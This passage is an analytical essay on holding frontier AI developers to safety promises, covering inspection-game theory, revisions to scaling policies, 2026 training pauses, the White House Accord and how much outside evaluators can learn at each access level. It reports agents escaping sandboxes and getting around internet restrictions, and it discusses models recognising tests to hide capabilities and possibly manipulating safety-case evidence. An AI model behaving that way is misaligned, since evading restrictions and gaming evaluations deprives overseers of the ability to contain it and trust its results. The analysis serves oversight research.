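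The evidence supports only part of Tsebelis's result. He cites a 1978 review that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, but that is only weak evidence that they don't. Laboratory experiments are more useful. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to one AI system checking another's work, reports that higher punishment reduces inspection in the laboratory, as the theory predicts, but that offenders respond to penalties more than they should in equilibrium. Raising fines therefore probably deters some breaches, though fewer than a calculation with a fixed π would suggest.

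### Committing to inspect

Higher penalties lose their effect because the inspector decides afresh each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler studied what happens if the inspector instead announces an inspection strategy and is bound by it. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calls this "inspector leadership" and finds that the inspector can commit to the same random schedule it would use without a binding commitment, but the other side now obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

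In the example, if the overseer commits to inspecting slightly more than 85% of the time, the developer gains nothing from a breach. The overseer's average loss falls from 1.11 to about 0.86, since it pays for inspections but no longer suffers undetected breaches. A higher fine now helps, because it lowers the inspection rate the overseer must commit to.

An overseer committed to inspections must spend money inspecting a developer that it expects to find compliant. Tsebelis points out that once violations stop, the police want to relax. The overseer would therefore need something harder to abandon than a statement of intent, such as a legal duty to inspect on a set schedule, protected funding, or a lottery that its own managers cannot override.

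India's data-protection rules require the most significant holders of personal data to undergo an independent audit every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through an example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three. The paper concludes that the answer is better detection or better-chosen samples rather than more auditors. Under its own formula, however, perfect detection would raise the 32% only to 40%, while examining all 20 controls would raise it to 80%, so the conclusion depends on automated checks being much cheaper than additional staff. The figure for three audits also assumes that the fault stays in place for three years, but a developer could finish a forbidden training run between two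 annual audits.

A developer can also count inspections and breach once they run out. In Dresher's game, as von Stengel describes it, the violator breaks the rules at most once, any inspection at that moment catches him, and he then loses as much as he would have gained. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over four quarters. By von Stengel's formula, he should inspect with probability 1/5 in the first quarter. If he hasn't yet used the inspection, he should inspect with probability 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third, and with certainty in the fourth. A developer that breaches immediately has only a 20% chance of being caught. It could also wait for the inspection, which happens before the last quarter 60% of the time, and then breach without risk. The inspector would do better to decide at random each quarter, with a one-in-four chance of a visit regardless of earlier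 visits. That uses one inspection a year on average, but the developer never knows whether another is coming.

### Whether silence is bad news

Inspections might be unnecessary if developers had good reason to disclose the truth themselves. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a seller who knows a product's quality might reveal it without being legally required to. Their argument is now known as unravelling.

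In a simple example, five developers have safety scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. Each knows its own score and can prove it. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish their scores. The average among the silent developers falls to 2, and the developer with 3 publishes. The average then falls to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes. Only the least safe developer has nothing to gain from publishing, so outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

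This argument doesn't describe the AI industry very well, because it relies on conditions that developers often don't meet. All 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' transparency index said too little about overlap between their training data and their tests, but they can hardly all have been hiding the worst possible answer.

A company's silence about safety is evidence of carelessness only if safe companies can prove they are safe and disclose that proof at little cost or risk. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, so a safe company may have no convincing way to stand out. Companies can also have innocent reasons for silence, such as keeping security details from thieves, and careless companies can give the same reasons.

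Outsiders also have to know that a developer has something to disclose, and with internal models they often don't. A developer that has never run a test can truthfully say it has no result, so a developer that fears a bad result has a reason not to run the test. A rule requiring developers to run the test and state publicly whether they did would remove that excuse.

Finally, someone has to notice the silence and act on it. Customers who choose a model for its price and ability may not care about a missing safety report. Confidentiality agreements make silence harder to interpret, because an evaluator who says nothing may have found nothing or may lack permission to speak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes possible rules ranging from publishing nothing about an outside review to reporting on it publicly in detail. Complete secrecy may make developers more willing to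 admit reviewers, but the public then cannot judge a review's scope, quality or conclusions. The paper suggests that standard ratings could help readers compare developers where the assessments are similar enough. Such ratings would also make a missing one easier to spot, which would restore some of the pressure that unravelling depends on.

### What the formulas take for granted

All of these calculations assume the gain is known, but nobody knows what a breach of the sample promise would be worth. If the overseer assumes a gain of 10% of turnover and the true figure is 20%, the necessary detection rate is 87% rather than 77%, even when detection removes the gain. Tsebelis shows that his equilibrium survives a little uncertainty about the other side's payoffs, but here the uncertainty could be very large. The developer may not know the figure either, and it could rise quickly if a rival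 were close behind. A company that expects to fail unless it releases a better model soon may care little about a fine due in two years.

An inspector also has to recognise a breach when he sees one. The sample promise is vague about the duty to halt, so even an inspector with full access to the logs may be unable to tell whether the developer broke its word. He then has to convince a court. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a model of legal penalties where people oversee AI, gives this last step a separate probability, using values calibrated from published evidence rather than measured directly. If an overseer inspects 90% of the time, finds 90% of the breaches it inspects and can prove 90% of those it finds, the developer is penalised for only about 73% of its breaches, which is below the 77% needed in the example. The same paper considers reviewers who rely on the same underlying AI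 model as the company under review. This shared reliance would lower d if both missed the same errors.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. If the overseer always inspects and wrongly fines a compliant developer 20% of the time, the detection power needed in the example rises from 77% to about 82%.

Large breaches may be easier to detect. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies companies that copy a rival's model by training on its outputs, and assumes that the chance of detection rises with the amount copied. Under the paper's assumptions, a finite penalty can deter copying entirely. Similarly, continuing a halted training run for months would leave more traces in chip and electricity records than continuing it for a day. The result is less reassuring for breaches that use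 little computing power but have serious effects, such as a short round of extra training that removes a model's safeguards.

An overseer can make up for poor detection with enormous fines only if the developer can pay them. Holmstrom notes that even very rare checks are enough if a check reveals the agent's action exactly and penalties can be high, but elsewhere in his model the agent's wealth limits what the principal can take. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as a possible distortion in the frontier AI industry, and also considers whether the industry is too big to fail. A government that relied on a developer's models might hesitate to bankrupt it, and a developer that expected this would take the threat of a large fine less seriously.

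A fixed cap on fines weakens deterrence even when companies can pay. Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to a series of violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft provides enough for a bomb. His inspector can follow the same schedule throughout without knowing how many thefts have succeeded. But he assumes that the penalty is proportional to the reward. A capped fine can't keep rising with the reward, so it deters the most valuable breach least.

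Some dangers involve no breach. If a model recognises a test and hides a capability, the developer will see a low score and continue training in good faith. Penalties cannot deter a company from breaking a promise it believes it is keeping, although they may encourage it to test more carefully.

Even effective deterrence allows some breaches. Becker aims to minimise the total loss from crime and from fighting it, which normally means leaving some crime unprevented. In the inspection game, a breach rate of 5.6% per decision gives a 44% chance of at least one breach in ten decisions. That may be acceptable for speeding or late paperwork, where the damage is limited and a fine can follow the offence. But if a breach could release a weapon design or let someone steal the weights, neither fining the developer nor deleting the model would repair the harm. An overseer would then want to see the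 evidence before the developer resumed its run, so that missing records delayed the run instead of concealing a breach. The overseer would still need a way to detect a developer that resumed without permission.

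## Developers' own promises to stop at a threshold

The sample promise simplifies commitments that frontier developers have been publishing since September 2023, when Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It adds that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. But developers still write the thresholds themselves, and they have often rewritten them.

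### From test to pause

The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the whole sequence, which went roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability needs.
2. Staff test a model thoroughly once its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) has grown fourfold, or after six months of further improvements.
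3. They argue from the results that the model is still well short of the threshold.
4. If they can't make that argument, the company adds the safeguards before deploying the model, and assesses it again in case it needs even stronger ones.
5. If the safeguards aren't adequate, the company does not go on to train or deploy the model.

The third step was new. Under the 2023 edition, Anthropic had to use tests it had specified in advance. It dropped this requirement because fixed tests may miss new risks, and because its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons, but the change made the promise harder to check. An outsider with the results can see whether a model exceeded a published pass mark, but must use judgment to decide whether it is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

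Anthropic did not fully keep even its early rules. Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to report the lapses in its public log of the policy, which includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the margin with a looser requirement.

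### Who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in much the same way. OpenAI sets thresholds for High and Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches them. Both companies revise their frameworks regularly, so these details, which come from the 2025 versions, may have changed.

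All three developers set their own thresholds and run most of the tests themselves, sometimes with outside help. They differ a little in who makes the final decisions.

| Developer | Who decides whether the safeguards suffice | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
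| OpenAI (April 2025) | The company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The leadership, advised by the same group |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An internal governance body | The company |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors.

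Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outside reviewers a narrow role. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Its officers, its board or the trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop the company from going ahead. A third party also checks each year that Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the quality of its decisions.

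### Thresholds that move

The threshold for a "highly capable" model concerns AI that automates AI research. Under the policy's February 2026 wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant twice as much progress in AI or twice as much work from each researcher. In April Anthropic specified progress in AI, which is the more demanding reading because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double progress. In the company's example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement and a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold one, because two years of ninefold gains multiply.

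In July Anthropic revised the definition again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, finds it plausible that automation is largely responsible, and thinks further acceleration is likely. If AI tools made research three times as productive but other sources of progress declined so much that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend would probably continue instead of speeding up, and concedes that the idea behind the threshold has been hard to turn into a usable definition.

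Nothing suggests that these edits were dishonest, and Anthropic's published record of every edit makes them unusually easy to criticise. But the trigger now depends on an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Anthropic holds most of the evidence for that estimate, and outsiders couldn't make it from the published test scores alone.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The requirement had been to protect model weights from theft by all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state, but the edit excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that people seeking weapons would more probably trick the public version of a model than steal its weights. That may well be right, but the company narrowed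 the requirement just before it had to meet it.

### Promises that stop suiting their makers

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper about government policy. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, and people who expect this will build. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy was best when the government chose it but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen without anyone lying or changing their values.

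A threshold commitment has the same structure. Suppose that making the promise brings a developer a benefit B, such as easier recruitment or less pressure for regulation. The promise falls due with probability p, and halting then costs C. A developer can sincerely make the promise if:

B > pC

By the time the promise falls due, the developer has already received most of B. If breaking its word costs R in lost reputation and penalties, it does better to halt only if:

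C ≤ R

Suppose a developer gains 3 units by promising to halt at a threshold, would lose 10 by halting, and has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold. The expected loss is 2, so the promise is worth making. But if the developer reaches the threshold and would lose only 4 by breaking the promise, the promise isn't worth keeping. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, so an honest developer also loses something by being unable to bind itself.

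A developer can amend the promise instead of breaking it. If A is the harm it suffers from criticism for amending, it halts only when C exceeds neither A nor R. A is normally smaller than R, because the company can give reasons for amending and nobody can accuse it of a breach. Anthropic has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. A rule that any weakening takes effect only after, say, a year would keep the old promise in force for models already in training. The rule itself would also have to be hard to amend.

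In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the promise to pause. On 10 February it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite. The policy had previously committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

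These dates fit the theory, since Anthropic withdrew a promise as it became more likely to have to keep it, but they don't prove that this was the motive. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on that subject for Opus 4.6 anyway. A developer that honestly learned its promise was a mistake would also have amended it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company amended a promise because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient, which is a good reason not to leave the power to amend with the company that made the promise.

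Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and says are not hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. This is a better measure than most because it uses outsiders' results, though Anthropic made the comparison itself.

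### If rivals go ahead

Anthropic justified the rewrite by citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards. Neither requirement applies if one rival is close behind and careless, which is when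 the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

The duties to delay also don't apply if Anthropic doesn't know which scenario it is in, and the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell. Rivals are therefore opaque to each other as well as to regulators, and a developer that doesn't know what its rivals are doing has no duty to delay. A developer could instead promise to delay unless it had good evidence that a rival was going ahead. That would be a greater sacrifice for the developer, and Anthropic would say that it rewards rivals who hide what they are doing.

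OpenAI and Google DeepMind have escape clauses too. OpenAI's April 2025 text allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures depends partly on whether others in the field adopt them.

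All this relies on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others are already creating. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%, and it would fall to about 7.8% if one developer stopped. Each can truthfully argue that stopping would remove less than a fifth of the risk. If the risk came from a capability all five were about to release, one developer stopping alone would remove almost none of it. All five could reason correctly this way and together create a risk none of them would accept.

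Anthropic has some safeguards against abusing the argument about competitors. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, which must also compare Anthropic with its competitors. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Outsiders would at least learn how Anthropic justified its decision.

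Some critics reply that the original promise was unconditional, and that a company that meant "we will pause if others do" could have written that in 2023. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy. He argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing there itself, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are still badly inadequate.

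Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that is ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull its rivals towards better practices. As evidence, he says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This effect is plausible for measures that help with hiring, but it is much weaker evidence that rivals would copy a costly halt.

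### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks and covered only the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) that prepares models for release.

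The second pause, in September, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed several security incidents, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. In one, an agent doing a search task during training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI says the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage.

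Outsiders had independent evidence of some of the failures that led to these pauses, because the victims included other organisations, but they had almost no independent evidence of the pauses themselves. The announcement, the description of what had stopped and the estimate of the cost all came from OpenAI. On 1 December, more than two months after the September pause began, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the pause was in force. A promise to halt is hard to rely on if the public can't tell whether the halt has ended.

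OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that the *Wall Street Journal* linked to internal safety tests. Outsiders can easily confirm that a company is not selling a model, but they can't see how badly it did in the tests or whether staff are using it internally.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company announced it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Anthropic described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. It had gone public eleven days before the announcement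 and was under pressure to satisfy investors.

The announcement is some evidence that developers will give something up without being forced. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and as announced it ends on a set date, whether or not a safeguard has passed a test. Outsiders will see whether new models appear, but not when training would otherwise have started. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because Anthropic is using the time partly to set up more secure computing systems.

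### Making the developer prove safety

Under the sample promise, training continues unless a test shows danger. A safety case reverses this by requiring the developer to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, so missing evidence counts against the developer. In Britain, offshore oil companies already need the regulator to accept a safety case before they may operate an installation.

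The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has the named capability, and their test detects it 80% of the time with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it has the capability falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. The run would continue under the sample promise, but if a safety case had to show that the chance was below 1%, the run would stop until staff found better evidence. Repeating the test would help only if it might detect a capability it missed the first time, which is unlikely if the model recognises the test.

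On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate before their models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that the proof for the first level should focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does, since OpenAI finds this monitoring harder as models improve. The company argues that common standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind. It says it now makes decisions about safeguards without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

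OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability P to a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), its perplexity is P^(−1/N), and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of dangerous tasks.

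Perplexity is nonetheless an awkward basis for a common limit, because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each assigning it a probability of 1 in 2^100. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 25, their perplexities are 4 and 16 respectively. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

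More importantly, OpenAI's text doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. If the developer both writes and approves the safety case, it bears the burden of proof in name only, because nobody else can reject the case. Its managers can ask for a better argument, but they can also accept a weak one because they need the product.

Anthropic's policy has the same gap. Since version 3.0, it has asked for "strong arguments" instead of fixed lists of safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. The policy also says that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a safety case, and that they could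 manipulate the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the finished argument would be unlikely to notice the manipulation.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought several developers' promises into one text. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the clauses, which set out four layers of control:

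- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

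*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord's third layer does oblige companies to let somebody else look at their controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor, specifies no single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards in regular meetings. None of the four layers contains a capability threshold or a duty to stop training. A company could discover that its model had the capability named in the sample promise, tell its auditor and its board, and continue training without breaching anything it had signed. The accord therefore adds a possible verifier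 to the companies' own frameworks but does not change their triggers or consequences.

The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun giving outside evaluators access to their offices and systems. In his November essay, Amodei went much further than the accord and called for laws requiring risk assessments of models used only inside companies, as well as tests by government agencies or other outside organisations.

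## What an outside test can show at each level of access

The White House Accord includes a promise of outside auditors. How much they can find out depends on what the developer gives them, which could range from an ordinary customer account to the model's weights, the company's records and interviews with its staff.

A 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors started much of the current debate by arguing that black-box access (access to a model's outputs only) is insufficient for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that argument, but Casper co-wrote it too, so it is not independent support for his view. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box result depends heavily on which inputs the evaluator chooses. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable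 at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off). Developers worry that deeper access would expose their secrets. Casper's group replied that evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### From outputs to weights

Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

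Evaluators with no special access test the released product as ordinary customers. If it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests, and any danger they find is in a product customers can already use. The developer's terms may also forbid the testing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven major developers, none of which comprehensively protected outside safety researchers. Their terms did not allow anyone to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Some of those terms may have changed since February 2025.

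Black-box access before release can give evaluators much more than customers get. The developer can switch off the filters, supply a helpful-only version that doesn't refuse, and share copies saved at different points in training. It can also show evaluators the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before answering, which helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. The weights stay secure, though a malicious evaluator could ask the helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack.

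With grey-box access, evaluators see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model would pick the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries. Evaluators who see only outputs would need 10,000 tries, on average, to see that answer once, but those who see the probabilities could read its probability after a single try. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on the evaluators' own examples. This sometimes brings out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better idea of what someone could do with stolen weights.

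White-box access lets evaluators view and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can look for signs of lying or hidden knowledge that don't appear in the output. Researchers have found harmful behaviour this way in freely downloadable models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

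Each increase in access gives evaluators more to leak or steal. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and activations might help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with interfaces, temporary accounts and logs of what evaluators open. Evaluators' questions need protection too. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private tests.

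### Records, staff and time

Some facts about a developer can't be learned by testing its model, whatever the level of access. Evaluators who know what proportion of the training data concerns dangerous biology can guess which abilities to test for. If they know what tools the finished product can use, they can test the product instead of the model alone. Full reports of the developer's own tests show whether it published only the favorable results. A company that wants to share less can state whether its results agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI did for METR, but METR then has to trust OpenAI's statement.

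*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds records of the company's chip use, minutes of decisions, and staff interviews to the evidence auditors can use. Chip records may point to a training run that the company didn't mention. Interviews help auditors learn whether managers follow or bypass the written release procedure. Material at this level of access is also sensitive, because details of a filter help people evade it and full test transcripts may contain hazardous instructions.

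Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. In one to three weeks, they can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can't design new tests or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues believed that no developer had allowed more than 20 days, but Google DeepMind reportedly gave some testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro five weeks. During a long evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the results describe a version it never releases.

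Developers can partly compensate for a short evaluation by giving deeper access, because evaluators learn more from each query when they can see the model's word probabilities. But some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, a backdoor may be nearly impossible to find from outputs, even for someone who has the whole training data set.

### How far more data can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure these trade-offs. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the number of the model's internal layers the probe could access, the number of queries it could use and its size, and ran every combination 64 times.

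In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. Once the probe was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This difference in treatment is defined by the classifier's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In the second task, which is closer to the problem of an opaque developer, the probe had to detect when a company answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored it by the probability that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. With access only to outputs, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. Full access to the internals raised the average to roughly 0.69,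 but the probe still made many mistakes.

The third task was to detect lies told by four freely available language models. Giving the probes one internal layer, the one nearest the output, raised their score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes given 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers scored 0.90, while those given 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98.

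Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together, and that auditors and companies could trade one for another. Such trades seem possible in the first task, but no amount of data made up for missing access in the second, and data generally didn't make up for it in the third. An earlier experiment they cite also suggests that access matters, because a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only an interface did not.

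The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. More importantly, the researchers trained every probe on examples whose correct answers they knew. An auditor of a new frontier model won't have a reliable list of its lies to train a probe on. When Goyal and colleagues tried their best-equipped lie detectors on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the score fell to about chance for two of the models.

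### What a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a test n times and the model never does the dangerous thing. If its true chance of failure is p per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of (1 − p) is approximately −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np ≈ 3, which gives:

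p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. A popular model is used so often that even a rate this low could produce many failures.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the result still allows, at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
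| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. 1,000 failures a day might be tolerable if each is a bad summary, but not if each is an attempt to break into another company's computers.

The formula also requires independent runs, which repeating the same question doesn't provide. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model either always or never fails in a given scenario, the evaluator has only 30 observations. The bound is then nearly 10% of scenarios.

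Finally, the test has to resemble real use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model alone to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation. Evaluators can try to sample typical uses, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and better sampling may not fix that.

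### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that a model's failure rate is the same in a test as in use. Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests and always behaves well in those. A failure then appears in a test run with probability (1 − s)p, so the bound on failures in ordinary use becomes:

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − s)n)

If the model recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

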